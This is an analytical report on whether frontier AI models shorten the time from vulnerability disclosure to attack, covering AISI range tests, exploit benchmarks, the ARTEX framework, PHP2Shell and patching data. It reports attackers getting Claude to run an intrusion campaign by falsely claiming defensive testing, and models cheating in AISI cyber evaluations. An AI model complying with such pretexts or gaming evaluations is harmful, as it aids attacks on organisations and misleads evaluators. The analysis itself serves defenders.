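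The five hours in Engadget's headline refers to GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run, which took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50. The medians are a better guide to typical performance. Twelve successes in twelve attempts are also stronger evidence of reliability than the earlier results, because a model that succeeds three times in four on average would have only about a 3% chance of succeeding in all twelve.

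AISI told the models to gain control of the company's research systems but gave them no advice on how to do it. The models formed hypotheses, tested them and built their own tools, which AISI had not seen models do in its earlier ranges. This suggests they were doing more than recalling known attacks.

But a misconfigured router let the models reach protected internal services without first breaking into the outward-facing machines. They had no passwords, but AISI still describes the starting position as "assumed compromise". Zero Energy is therefore good evidence about what a model can do inside a network, but much weaker evidence about getting into one. Still, moving through a network is where NCSC expected in January 2024 that AI would help least over the next two years.

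Two other conditions made the network easier to attack. AISI had switched off a Windows feature that protects stored credentials, because the feature clashed with the simulation software. The systems also lacked updates issued from September onwards when AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra between 10 and 13 November. Many real companies are at least two months behind on updates, so this second condition is fair.

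The models' cyber safeguards, which AISI disabled for its tests, are a larger obstacle for attackers, according to AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026). OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra with tighter safeguards for risky security work and reserves a more permissive version for approved users, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). An attacker would have to get around the safeguards, obtain approved access or use another model.

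OpenAI rates both GPT-6.2 models "Critical" for cybersecurity, its highest level. Under OpenAI's definition, a model qualifies if it can develop working zero-day exploits for many hardened critical systems without human help, or if it can carry out a new kind of end-to-end attack on a hardened target when given a high-level goal. AISI considers Zero Energy to be evidence for the second capability.

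Tests on real products give a more mixed picture. The security company Irregular compared GPT-6 Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol on FrontierCyber, a set of challenges that use real software and hardware. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports these success rates:

| Difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |

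GPT-6 Astra did much better, but it failed every elite challenge and most of the medium and hard ones. Both models did better on hard challenges than on medium ones, so Irregular's labels evidently don't match how difficult the challenges are for models. A model that fails at one level may therefore still succeed at the next.

### NCSC's "step change"

NCSC published its blog post on the "step change" on the same day as AISI's results. In the post, deputy chief technology officer Peter Haigh called Zero Energy a significant step up and wrote that the progress of frontier models "changes the risk calculus for all organisations". He advised organisations to review any risk analysis from 2025 or earlier, because it was probably out of date.

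Haigh wrote that the result "should not be read as proof" that AI can reliably compromise any hardened organisation, a passage quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*. But he thought it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could compromise some share of British company networks on their own. "Perhaps likely" isn't a term on the probability yardstick, and the post isn't a formal assessment. A handful of badly run networks would also be enough to count as "some share".

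He reasons that Zero Energy may be better protected than many real networks, which is plausible given the security practices NCSC says it commonly finds. But Zero Energy is also small and, unlike most companies, has no cloud services or real users. These would give an attacker more ways in but also much more to search through, and the test can't show which effect is larger.

Haigh expected open-weight models to match Astra's cyber skills during 2027, based on a lag of four to six months. AISI's published estimate of the lag is four to seven months, down from six to ten for most of 2025. However, AISI warned that its estimate doesn't predict whether open models will repeat the recent jumps by Mythos and GPT-5.5, which came before Astra's.

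The post's most demanding advice is to find and fix vulnerabilities in internet-facing systems "within hours, not days". Zero Energy provides little evidence for this. AISI didn't measure how long the models took to exploit a newly published vulnerability, and the models' head start let them skip the internet-facing systems that the advice covers. The advice may still be good, but experiments on published vulnerabilities provide better evidence for it.

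### From published flaw to working exploit

In the best-known early experiment, in 2024, Fang and colleagues gave a GPT-4 agent the descriptions of 15 published vulnerabilities. The agent exploited 87% of them, according to *FORGE* (2026), a paper on exploit generation. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) reports that GPT-3.5, open-source models and commercial scanning tools exploited none.

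Because the sample is small, 13 successes out of 15 are consistent with a true success rate anywhere from about 62% to 96%, even if the 15 flaws were typical. The flaws may not have been typical. On CVE-Bench, a set of 40 critical flaws in web applications, the best result in a similar setting was 13%.

*From CVE Entries to Verifiable Exploits* (2025) introduced CVE-Genie, a system that *FORGE* also describes, and reported a much larger test. CVE-Genie takes a vulnerability's CVE record, rebuilds the flawed software in an isolated environment and tries to produce an exploit that an automatic check can verify. It succeeded on 51% of 841 vulnerabilities at $2.77 each. A success typically took 18 minutes and about $2, while a failure averaged up to 35 minutes and $4.

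CVE-Genie couldn't set up the software in 110 cases, and in 198 it reached its limit of only 45 minutes or $5 per vulnerability. Its 51% success rate partly reflects those limits. If higher limits had let it succeed in all 198 cases, the rate would have been about 75%, though some would surely have failed anyway.

At CVE-Genie's average cost, an attacker could have tried to exploit all 57,883 vulnerabilities that Zero Day Clock counted in the first eight months of 2026 for about $160,000. The success rate would be lower than in CVE-Genie's tests, because the system needs a copy of the original project to rebuild, and many commercial products have no public source code. A criminal group could afford this, but it would do better to spend the money on the few hundred most promising flaws.

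*Patch-to-PoC* (2026) covers a harder kind of software, the kernel at the core of the Linux operating system. The researchers tested models on known kernel flaws in two settings. The models reproduced 47 flaws in an average of 19 minutes on the Medium setting, and 56 in an average of 12 minutes on XHigh. Each success cost about $2.50 in both settings, and nearly all came within an hour.

*ExploitBench* (2026) distinguishes triggering a bug, which may only crash the program, from exploiting it to run the attacker's own code. Exploiting a bug is a separate skill and usually harder, because modern software has several layers of protection against it. Studies that count triggering a bug as a success can make attackers look closer to a working exploit than they are.

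*ExploitGym* (2026) tests that second skill directly with 898 tasks based on real vulnerabilities in popular software. In each task, the model starts with proof that the flaw exists and has to turn it into an exploit that runs code without permission. GPT-6 Astra scored 42.4%, according to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*.

| Study | Sample | What counts as success | Result | Time and cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
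| Fang and colleagues | 15 published flaws | Exploit | 87% | – |
| CVE-Bench | 40 critical web flaws | Exploit | 13% at best | – |
| CVE-Genie | 841 published flaws | Exploit that passes an automatic check | 51% | 18 minutes per success; $2.77 per flaw |
| *Patch-to-PoC* | Known Linux kernel flaws | Reproducing the flaw | 47 and 56 flaws | 19 and 12 minutes; about $2.50 per success |
| *ExploitGym*, with GPT-6 Astra | 898 real flaws | Running code without permission | 42.4% | – |

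The percentages don't form a trend. GPT-6 Astra is far more capable than GPT-4 but scored less than half as high, because it was tested on *ExploitGym*, which is much harder. The times and costs are more consistent. When a model succeeded in CVE-Genie or *Patch-to-PoC*, it usually did so in well under an hour and for a few dollars.

### The choice of vulnerabilities

GPT-6 Astra's results on ExploitBench are the strongest reason for caution about these scores. OpenAI announced that the model scored 100% on the original version, but according to noze, it scored 39% on a version rebuilt from vulnerabilities from the previous three months.

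The new flaws may simply have been harder. Another likely explanation is that the model was partly reproducing answers from its training data for the older flaws, since security researchers often publish write-ups and exploit code in the months after a disclosure. An attacker trying to use a flaw on the day of its disclosure has no such material, so the 39% is the more relevant figure for the patch window. That is still a very high share of the recent flaws in the set for a model to be able to exploit.

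Researchers also tend to choose flaws that they can test easily. They need software that they can install automatically and a clear way to check whether the attack worked. Company firewalls and remote-access products, which attackers value highly, are harder to obtain and set up, as are industrial controllers. Such samples probably under-represent flaws like the one in FortiOS that attackers were slow to exploit in 2023.

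Cheating can inflate scores. AISI reported in July 2026 that it had found models cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. A model that finds the flag by an unintended shortcut may get full marks without having done the task. An attacker could use a shortcut that exists in a real system, but not one that exists only because of how the evaluators built the test.

### Defenders and detection

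Zero Energy had automated protection on its machines, which the earlier ranges lacked, but no security team. AISI therefore can't say whether the models would have avoided detection or kept their access once someone noticed them.

This matters a great deal for an attack that takes 15 hours, because a good security team watching around the clock might spot the intruder in that time and disconnect the affected machines. Haigh thought such attacks would be detectable but pointed out that detection helps only if defenders react in time. Many smaller organisations have nobody on duty at night.

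In June 2026, the British government acknowledged in DSIT and NCSC's *When AI Leaves the Lab* that tests in synthetic environments give a limited understanding, and the two bodies began trying out frontier models in the government's own cyber defence. AISI plans to test the next version of Zero Energy from starting points both outside and inside the network, which should at least separate the ability to break into a network from the ability to move around inside it.

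Some omissions make the models look weaker than they are. The models had no internet access during the Zero Energy runs, so they couldn't look anything up. AISI also didn't measure how much the models could help a human attacker, who could choose the target and step in when the model got stuck. AISI calls its results "a floor, not a ceiling". This is right for the models' raw ability, but not for what criminals can do to a defended company, because criminals would face obstacles that AISI left out.

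### An exploit in hours is not an attack in hours

An attacker who can get an exploit in 20 minutes still has to know about the flaw, have a suitable model and find a victim who hasn't patched. The exploit also has to work on the victim's system, which may differ from the laboratory copy. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* quotes AISI making a similar point about Zero Energy, that an attacker would need to gain initial access and "avoid or outpace" any security team. Mathur doubts that such barriers would stop an attack, and may be right about poorly defended companies.

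Exploitation records suggest that attackers leave most flaws unused for reasons other than the difficulty of writing an exploit. CVE-Genie could exploit half of its sample for a few dollars each in 2025. Yet Google saw attacks on only one in 431 of the vulnerabilities disclosed in the first eight months of 2026, and VulnCheck's count of flaws exploited within a month of publication was flat through June. The samples differ, and attackers may have been slow to adopt AI. But the gap between half and one in 431 is so wide that most flaws must go unused for other reasons, such as having too few worthwhile victims.

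*ExploitGym* is the most relevant test for sought-after flaws that are hard to exploit, like the one in FortiOS, because its tasks require models to get past the protections that slow experts down. If a model can do that for two in five such flaws, attackers with unrestricted access to it could save days or weeks on each of those.

For some groups, writing the exploit may already take up almost all of the time between a vulnerability's disclosure and their attack. They watch for new disclosures and keep lists of exposed machines, so they can attack as soon as they have a working exploit, as many did with PHP2Shell. Cutting exploit development from a week to an hour would give defenders nearly a week less to patch against these groups.

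## Reports of attackers using AI

By December 2026, Anthropic, Google, the FBI and several national cyber agencies had reported real attacks in which AI did much of the work. In the reports that explain how the attackers got in, they mostly used weak passwords, leaked keys or badly configured systems, so prompt patching wouldn't have kept them out. The reports are better evidence that AI speeds up intrusions than that it shortens the time defenders have to patch a new flaw. PHP2Shell has the clearest timeline of any case in which attackers tried to exploit a newly published flaw before defenders patched it, but nobody has shown that those attackers used AI.

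### The first reported campaigns

In September 2025 the security company Check Point said attackers were using HexStrike AI, a framework that connects language models to about 150 security tools, to exploit new vulnerabilities in Citrix NetScaler appliances. Amit Weigman, a director at the company, said a task that might take a person days or weeks could now start "in under 10 minutes". The evidence was screenshots of forum posts by alleged attackers, according to iTnews' *Agentic cyber security AI abused for Citrix Netscaler attacks*. The posters may have been boasting, and a task that starts within ten minutes can still take days or fail.

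Two months later, Anthropic had much better evidence, because the attackers were using its own model, Claude. It announced that a Chinese state-sponsored group had tried to break into about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. The group got Claude to cooperate by falsely telling it that it was working for a security firm doing defensive tests. Claude then carried out 80 to 90% of the operation by itself, according to a summary by the law firm Paul, Weiss, *Anthropic disrupts first documented case of large scale AI orchestrated cyberattack* (2025). People stepped in fewer than seven times, at critical decisions, according to *Agentic attacks demand agentic defenses*, a TechRadar opinion piece by an executive at the software company GitLab.

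Those figures measure how much of the work Claude did, but not how soon it attacked after a flaw was disclosed. An operation could be 90% automated and still rely on a flaw that had been public for a year.

Google's early findings were more modest. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) reports that attackers became more productive at reconnaissance, social engineering and malware development in the last quarter of 2025. Google also reported disrupting a campaign in 2026 that used a zero-day developed with AI, whereas ANSSI had found no such case by February. This campaign concerns AI's help in discovering vulnerabilities, not in exploiting them before defenders install a patch, since no patch existed.

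The Blaze's *Google and FBI warn the public* (2026) quotes a later Google threat report as stating that attackers increasingly use AI to "fully automate the reverse engineering of patches" and then attack servers that still lack the fix, without human intervention. This would shorten the time to exploit an n-day, leaving defenders less time to patch. However, the quoted passage doesn't name an attacker or a vulnerability or give a time, and in its study of exploitation trends Google called the same practice only "possible".

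### ARTEX

ARTEX, the framework that Storm-0940 used in the campaign Canada described, appeared on the code-sharing site GitHub only in July 2026. Its author presented it as a penetration-testing tool, which security teams use to find weak points by attacking their own networks. It coordinates several AI agents but has no model of its own, so the user must connect one. The author withdrew it on 8 October after reports of abuse, but copies and a paid version still circulate.

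The FBI warned on 13 November that a variety of attackers had been using ARTEX since at least August, in sectors from healthcare to semiconductors. Infosecurity Magazine's *FBI Highlights Growing Abuse of AI-Driven Pentesting Framework ARTEX* (2026) reports that the bureau considers the tool particularly good at finding overlooked systems, such as supplier portals, the servers behind mobile apps and old, poorly monitored services. The FBI also said that ARTEX lets people with little expertise carry out sophisticated attacks.

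Like Canada's agency, the FBI reported intrusions in which attackers gained privileged access in under three hours. Security experts pointed out in IBTimes Australia's *FBI Sounds Alarm as Artex AI Hacking Tool Breaches Networks* (2026) that this figure describes the fastest cases, not an average. Some victims were also easy targets. Attackers took the personal data of about 67,000 people from South Korean financial institutions that lacked basic protections such as multifactor authentication, a login step in addition to the password.

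The number of victims in an attack on customers of ConnectWise, which makes IT management software, depends heavily on whether attempts count. Infosecurity Magazine reports that the attack "enabled access" to more than 2,250 organisations' systems. According to iAfrica's *FBI Warns AI Hacking Tool ARTEX Is Powering Fast, Automated Cyberattacks Worldwide* (2026), the attackers tried to get into that many, and the security company Huntress identified at least 162 that they had compromised.

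The figures for Vapor Panda, a Chinese espionage group, differ even more. The Vanguard USA's *FBI Warns ARTEX AI Agents Automate Cyberattacks* (2026), citing the security company CrowdStrike, reports that the group breached about 140 targets in 11 days. iAfrica, also citing CrowdStrike, reports that the group attacked more than 200 organisations and compromised at least nine. In the first report, "breached" may just mean "attacked". If the lower figures are right, fewer than one in ten of the attempts in each campaign are known to have succeeded. There are still many victims, because ARTEX makes it easy to try hundreds of organisations at once.

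Amazon's decoy servers recorded ARTEX agents in use between 3 October and 5 November. In the largest campaign, the attackers stole access keys for AI models and used them to pay for the AI that searched for more keys. As with ConnectWise, the attackers were after logins. A fully patched company could still lose a key that a developer had left in a public file.

### Japan's breach reports

Japan's privacy regulator, the Personal Information Protection Commission, received 830 reports of breaches through unauthorised access in the first 16 days of October 2026. The total since April reached 2,094, compared with 1,256 in the whole previous financial year, according to *Double Trouble* (2026), an article on Nippon.com. September had 303 reports, according to El Balad's *تصاعد في الهجمات السيبرانية يطال بيانات شخصية لنحو 260 مليون شخص* (2026), so the rate rose from about 10 a day to about 52.

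A separate count also suggests a rise, though a smaller one. The MM Research Institute recorded 193 incidents in October, 138% more than in September, according to TRT Haber's Turkish summary of a *Financial Times* report.

The evidence that AI caused the increase is thin. On 7 October the Jiji news agency wrote in *Japan Firms Increasingly Targeted by Cyberattacks* that AI "may be contributing". *Double Trouble* reports that many of the breaches "are thought to be" the work of attackers using AI tools, without saying who thinks so or why. Reports of individual cases are similarly vague. An attack on a contractor of the brokerage IwaiCosmo led to unauthorised orders in seven customers' accounts, and The Straits Times' *Data breach threatens to expose 125,000 staff records across Japan's police forces* says the attack is "believed" to have involved AI.

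The regulator's figures also count reports, and one attack can produce many of them. If an attacker breaks into a cloud provider, each affected customer may have to file its own report. Companies must report within a few days of discovering a breach, so some October reports may concern earlier break-ins that companies found only when the news prompted them to look.

A comparison with the United States makes it less likely that AI explains the whole jump. David Gibson, an analyst at MST Financial, found that Japan had about half as many reported incidents per person as the US from January to September, but 43% more in October. American companies were exposed to the same free tools, so if those tools alone had caused the jump, the American figures should have risen about as fast. Something specific to Japan probably contributed, such as a few groups concentrating on Japanese companies or an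 attack on a shared supplier. Those groups may well have used AI, but the incident totals don't measure AI use.

### The warnings of November and December

NCSC's notice of 24 November drew on incidents that organisations had reported. NCSC's *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (2026) describes "a marked rise" since September in attacks using what it calls agentic offensive frameworks, tools like ARTEX that let AI agents plan and carry out an attack with little supervision. *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) lists the advantages NCSC saw in these tools: they work faster than people, search exhaustively, learn immediately from failures and cost little to run. They can now find in minutes a forgotten key that might have gone unnoticed for years.

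The size of the reported rise in AI-driven attacks is unclear. *UK cyber centre reports sharp rise in AI-driven attacks*, a UA.News summary of a TechCrunch article, mentions only "several" incidents, some of which led to intrusions and disruption.

NCSC said that none of the weaknesses the attackers exploited were new. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Shares Guidance to Tackle Agentic Threat From ARTEX-Like Tools*, it also said that the frameworks were not exploiting known vulnerabilities. They were targeting default or leaked passwords, errors in the files that set up cloud systems, and weak APIs, the interfaces through which programs exchange data. Administrators can fix all of these, but not by installing a vendor's patch, and there is no disclosure date from which to measure a patch window.

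This also explains an apparent contradiction in the British statements. Three weeks earlier, when NCSC launched its Annual Review, *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reported that experts had not yet seen exploitation rise in line with the surge in vulnerabilities that vendors were finding, yet the "marked rise" had supposedly been under way since September. Both can be true if the extra attacks mostly used passwords and configuration errors rather than the newly discovered flaws.

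The US agency CISA issued a similar alert on 30 November. It had responded to "numerous" incidents involving these frameworks at federal agencies, state and local governments and operators of critical infrastructure, but gave no number. According to MeriTalk's *CISA Warns of Agentic AI-Fueled Cyberattacks Against Federal Agencies*, CISA judged that the frameworks let attackers work faster, reach more organisations and try more ways in, but do not change their techniques "or the vulnerabilities they target". CISA also recommended patching high-risk vulnerabilities first, so it evidently thought published flaws were part of the problem.

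The FBI followed with a public warning on 5 December that attackers had used AI in campaigns against critical infrastructure worldwide since at least October, with government and law enforcement among the targets. It described AI tools carrying out various stages of the intrusions with limited human involvement. (The warning uses "SI", for "super intelligence", instead of "AI" because an executive order requires American agencies to use that term.) *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government* (Skinner, 2026) reports that the bureau didn't identify the victims or the attackers.

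Hindustan Times' *FBI warns AI helping hackers automate attacks on US targets* cites a New York Times report that officials increasingly suspect China-linked hackers of using ARTEX in several recent intrusions. The targets were an unclassified CIA system, the FBI's database of warrants and background checks, and the Agriculture Department. The agencies have not confirmed China's involvement, and China denies it. Without an account of how the intruders got in, these cases provide no evidence about time to exploit.

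### PHP2Shell from discovery to attack

In the PHP2Shell case, unlike the others, defenders saw attackers target a specific pair of flaws, starting before the patch. Hacktron's *PHP2Shell* (2026) dates the main events around the patch's release, and other reports describe the attacks that followed.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Time from patch |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 11 August | Calif and OpenAI report the root cause to the PHP maintainers | −71 days |
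| 24 August | Wiz reports another route, found with AI's help | −58 days |
| 17 October | Amazon's decoys record the first known attempt | −4 days |
| 20 October | Information about the flaws leaks on the forum Hacker News | −1 day |
| 21 October, about 08:30 UTC | The security company ELLIO first sees scanning for the flaws | −5.5 hours |
| 21 October, 14:00 UTC | PHP publishes the patch and its advisories | 0 |
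| Same week | NCSC and the US National Security Agency tell organisations to update at once | 0 to 4 days |
| 23 October | A Chinese group begins a campaign that later breaches 25 servers | 2 days |
| 24 October | Attackers run commands on a researcher's decoys | 3 days |
| 27 October | CISA adds both flaws to its known-exploited list | 6 days |
| 30 October | Check Point's earliest date for attacks on its gateways | 9 days |

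The date of discovery is the least certain. The researchers' reports are from August, so the flaws must have been found a little earlier. Tom's Hardware says GPT-5.6 Sol found them in the week of 19 October, but that was the week they became public.

The time to exploit was three days, measured to the first dated success. Adel Karimi, a security researcher, ran decoy servers with a vulnerable version of PHP, and attackers ran commands on three of them a total of 35 times. Origo's *Milliónyi weboldalt érinthet a veszély* (2026) adds that Karimi had deliberately set up the servers to favour the attacker, so most real websites would have been harder to break into. Root.cz's *PHP2Shell je nyní úspěšně zneužíván v reálném prostředí* (2026) reports that a second researcher, Marcus Hutchins, confirmed the finding.

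Attackers may have breached real victims a day sooner. The security company Dream found that a Chinese group started probing companies in the US, Japan, Taiwan and South Korea on 23 October, then concentrated on Palo Alto Networks firewalls with outdated software. TechRadar's *Chinese hackers build PHP2SHELL exploit, use it to root 25 servers* (2026) reports that the attackers combined PHP2Shell with a Linux flaw, public since May, that gave them full control of the machine. The passages TechRadar quotes from Dream don't date the first successful breach, so it could have come on the 23rd or some days later.

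Attackers needed about two or three days to develop a working attack on the widely publicized PHP2Shell flaw. In the meantime they made millions of attempts, but security companies had not confirmed a success, according to Root.cz's *Miliony pokusů o zneužití chyby PHP2Shell, úspěšné napadení zatím nikdo nepotvrdil* (2026). The heavy traffic in the first two hours therefore made the time available to patch look shorter than it probably was. An administrator who updated the day after the release would probably have been safe, unless there was an earlier success that is still unknown.

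Attackers were delayed because they had to know the exact version and build of PHP on the server and get past a protection that moves a program's code and data to random places in memory each time it starts. The exploit code in circulation may not have helped much. IBTimes UK's *Hackers Launch Millions of Attacks as Critical PHP Flaws Threaten Websites Worldwide* (2026) describes the code that leaked on 20 October as a working tool, while Root.cz reports that the samples circulating before the patch did not work. Root.cz's account better fits the lack of early successes. Researchers at VulnCheck built an exploit that defeated the memory protection at about the same time as the attackers did.

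AI should save time on this kind of problem, and Wiz had used it that way in August. But nobody has published evidence that the attackers did. TechRadar describes the campaign that Dream found as "not automated". The group may still have used a model to help with the exploit, which would leave no trace on the victims' servers.

AI's clearest contribution was in uncovering the flaws. The underlying problem had gone unreported for more than a decade before Calif, OpenAI and Wiz all reported it within two weeks. The attacker of 17 October may have benefited from a leak during the ten weeks of private work on the patch. But the attacker could also have found the problem independently, perhaps with the same models, since three teams had found it within two weeks.

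### How anyone can tell that an attacker used AI

The company that runs a model is in the best position to know how attackers use it. Anthropic could see what the attackers of November 2025 asked Claude to do and how Claude responded. But a provider sees only its own users, and attackers have since moved elsewhere. When the FBI examined ARTEX servers that attackers controlled, it found that the attackers mostly used Chinese models, especially the DeepSeek Flash family, which was cheap and had few apparent safeguards against hacking. No provider can see what attackers do with an open-weight model on their own machines, and attackers who use a stolen key look like an ordinary customer to the provider. Reports from American AI companies are therefore likely to cover a shrinking share of attackers' AI use.

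Attackers' servers are nearly as informative when investigators can access them. Police in South Korea arrested seven suspects over attacks on more than 90 organisations. Most of the attacks involved ARTEX. A case like this can produce much firmer evidence than a victim's logs.

Counting servers from outside is less reliable. Researchers found more than 1,600 ARTEX control panels exposed to the internet in early November, and the company Infrawatch has tracked 8,105 machines running frameworks of this kind. Some presumably belong to legitimate testers, for whom the tools were written, and the counts leave out servers that attackers hide behind a firewall.

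Victims see only the requests that reach them. Agentic frameworks are currently easy to notice because they send large bursts of traffic. Help Net Security's *ARTEX, Cairn and friends* (2026) describes them as trading stealth for speed, though NCSC warned that future ones might not make that trade. But ordinary scanning software also sends such bursts, and a fast intrusion doesn't prove that the attacker used AI. The group that Dream tracked went from its first connection to lasting control of a firewall in under 15 minutes, apparently by hand.

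Reports of attackers using AI over-represent the uses that are easiest to detect. An AI agent that tries thousands of passwords leaves many traces, so investigators are likely to recognise it. An attacker who asks a model to explain a patch, then runs the resulting exploit manually, looks like any other attacker, so the shortage of confirmed cases is weak evidence that this use is rare. Using AI to analyse patches would also shorten the time to exploit more than automated password guessing would.

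Many of those who report AI attacks have something to gain from doing so. Check Point and CrowdStrike sell protection against such attacks. John Harmon of the software company Elastic, whom MeriTalk quotes on the FBI's ARTEX warning, said that defenders "must" automate too, and recommended using AI to do it. Anthropic's interests are more mixed, since its report showed both how capable Claude was and how attackers had got around its safeguards. Breached companies also have a motive to blame AI, because it is less embarrassing than admitting they left a default password in place.

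One reason to give the NCSC and CISA alerts more weight is that governments have less commercial interest in the threat. Both agencies also drew on incidents reported to them or handled by their own staff, whereas several forecasts earlier in the year relied on the same few tests. Both said the attackers' techniques and targets were familiar, which undercuts the more dramatic headlines.

### How much AI matters

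Some security companies think AI's role is easy to exaggerate. After a campaign against Fortinet's FortiGate firewalls, Arete's *Threat actor leverages AI to breach FortiGate devices* concluded that AI makes attackers more efficient but doesn't replace technical skill. ZeroFox's *Flash Report* (2026) describes an attacker who used commercial AI to develop and test ways of evading security software. AI sped up the work, but a person still ran the operation. Researchers discovered that case on 2 June, a month before ARTEX appeared, so it may no longer reflect how much attackers delegate to AI.

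The NCSC's remark that the new frameworks provide "no new capability" could also support the sceptics. If a leaked password was enough to get in, a person could have used it just as well.

Anthropic argues that a list of techniques misses what has changed. In a later analysis, it gave the November 2025 campaign its maximum risk score of 100, although the attackers used about as many techniques as medium-risk attackers do. They differed in using an AI agent to link the steps together. Anthropic also pointed out that MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of attack techniques, doesn't yet cover an agent that runs an attack and changes course by itself. The score is Anthropic's own, so it isn't enough to establish how dangerous the campaign was. But the point about the catalogue is sound, because two attacks can use the same techniques even if one requires a skilled team and the other only an AI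 subscription.

Florian Roth, head of research at the security company Nextron Systems, replies that skilled attackers used to be scarce, so they concentrated on valuable targets, and everyone else faced only crude automated scanning. He says AI agents are cheap enough that attackers can use them to study an ordinary company's custom software, old interfaces and forgotten web addresses. Companies can therefore no longer count on obscure systems being too much trouble to attack.

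Roth's argument is compatible with the sceptics' evidence, since a technically ordinary attack can still reach someone whom no skilled attacker would have bothered with before. If Roth is right, AI could also shorten the patch window without anyone writing exploits faster. Small companies have often had longer to patch than the time to exploit suggests, because attackers went after better targets first. If agents can go after everyone at once, small companies lose those extra days or weeks, even if the first attack on any target comes no sooner than before.

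## How quickly defenders patch, and what a shorter exploit time costs them

The harm a shorter time to exploit does to an organisation depends on how quickly it patches. Most organisations were slow even before the newest AI models appeared, and they got slower in 2025. Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2026) found that organisations fully fixed 26% of the vulnerabilities on CISA's known-exploited list in 2025, down from 38% in 2024. The median time to a full fix rose from 32 days to 43.

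### How long patching takes

The 43-day median probably understates the delay, because Verizon presumably calculated it only from the flaws that organisations finished fixing, and they didn't finish fixing about three-quarters of the listed flaws in 2025. But "fully fixed" is a strict standard, because missing a single server is enough to fail it.

Qualys, a security company that gave Verizon more than a billion patching records, counts each flaw on each machine as a separate case. *Inside the 2026 Verizon DBIR* (Abbasi, 2026) reports that 35% of cases were still open 28 days after CISA listed the flaw, up from 27% in 2024. About 9% had no prospect of a fix soon. Yet the median time from detecting a flaw to closing the case stayed at nine days. Many machines therefore get patches fairly quickly, but the slowest delay the full fix by weeks.

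A heavier workload explains the slowdown better than AI-assisted vulnerability research does. Such research grew rapidly only after the period Verizon's data cover, as Help Net Security points out. The median organisation had 11 listed flaws to patch the year before, according to CyberScoop, and about 50% more in the latest data. The number of cases in Qualys's data rose by 78% in a year, though some of that growth may come from Qualys scanning more machines.

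Abbasi concludes that manual patching has reached its limit and that only automation, which Qualys sells, can go faster. But his figures cast some doubt on that limit, because they imply that about 45% of cases were still open at day 28 in 2022 and that organisations improved a great deal before slipping back in 2025.

PHP2Shell let researchers compare organisations that needed the same fix at the same time. IPinfo's *Hosting Companies Patched PHP2Shell in Two Days. Most Cloud Servers Didn't* tracked the PHP version that live websites reported each day after the patch.

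| Websites | Fixed after two days | Fixed after two weeks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| On five networks whose hosting companies update PHP for customers | 95.6% | 96.4% |
| On four cloud providers, where owners install their own updates | 12.5% | 22.7% |
| On PHP 5.4 to 8.1, on any network | – | 2.8% |

These are minimum figures, since some suppliers fix PHP without changing its version number. IPinfo also excluded sites that already showed a fix on 22 October from the first two groups, which removes some of the quickest owners. But these details can't explain a gap as wide as 96% to 13%. Customers of the hosting companies didn't have to do anything, while cloud customers had to notice the problem and act.

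Cybernews' *PHP exploitation in full force* (2026) reports that upgrades surged for two days and then fell sharply, and that 32.5 million services were still running vulnerable versions after nearly a week.

### Why old and industrial systems lag

Owners of old software rarely move to a supported version, as the 2.8% in the last row of the table shows. Moving may require them to change the website's own code and test everything that depends on it. The maintainers published a fix for PHP 7.4 to 8.1 only as source code, and they published no fix for versions 5.4 to 7.3.

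Industrial equipment has the same problem, and updating it may also mean stopping a machine that is supposed to run all day. Sometimes there is no update. Clubic's *Deux fois plus de failles de sécurité recensées en 2026 qu'en 2025* (2026) reports that the manufacturer Copeland stopped issuing fixes in March 2026 for the XWEB EVO, a controller that runs a supermarket's refrigeration. VulnCheck later published 14 flaws in the device, one of which lets an attacker take full control with a single request and no password. VulnCheck's decoys recorded the first attempted attack 1 hour 40 minutes after the flaws appeared in the US vulnerability database. Owners can only disconnect the device, shield it from the internet or replace it.

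Owners of another brand, Danfoss, did disconnect theirs, but only after an attack. Attackers tampered with refrigeration in hundreds of French supermarkets on 11 and 12 October 2026. A few days earlier, IPinfo had found 1,324 Danfoss dashboards in France that anyone could reach from the internet. A month later, it found only 131. After researchers published six new flaws in Danfoss controllers on 11 November, the number fell only to 125 within two weeks. Some of the remaining owners may have updated their controllers and left them online, which IPinfo's count wouldn't show.

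### A simple model of exposure

Suppose that after a patch comes out, the share of machines without it halves every *h* days. If attacks start on day *t*, the share still exposed is

2^(−*t*/*h*)

An organisation with an *h* of 30 days has patched half its machines after a month and three-quarters after two. Qualys's figure of 35% still open at day 28 corresponds to an *h* of about 18.5 days, compared with about 15 days in 2024. The hosting companies in IPinfo's study had an *h* of roughly half a day.

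| *h* | Exposed if attacks start on day 30 | On day 5 | After 6 hours |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 30 days | 50% | 89% | 99% |
| 18.5 days | 32% | 83% | 99% |
| 3 days | 0.1% | 31% | 94% |
| Half a day | Almost none | 0.1% | 71% |

The slowest organisation's exposure in the table rises from 50% to 89% when attackers speed up from 30 days to five. A further cut to six hours adds only about 10 points, because nearly all its machines were already exposed. For the organisation with an *h* of three days, the cut from five days to six hours raises exposure from 31% to 94%. Further acceleration therefore hurts fast patchers most, at least as measured by the share of machines vulnerable when attacks begin.

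Cutting the exploit time from five days to six hours increases exposure most when *h* is about 1.1 days, from 4% to 85%. An organisation that halved its unpatched machines every hour would have less than 2% exposed after six hours. Organisations whose staff work hard to patch within a few days therefore lose the most protection, while those with near-instant automatic updates are still fairly safe.

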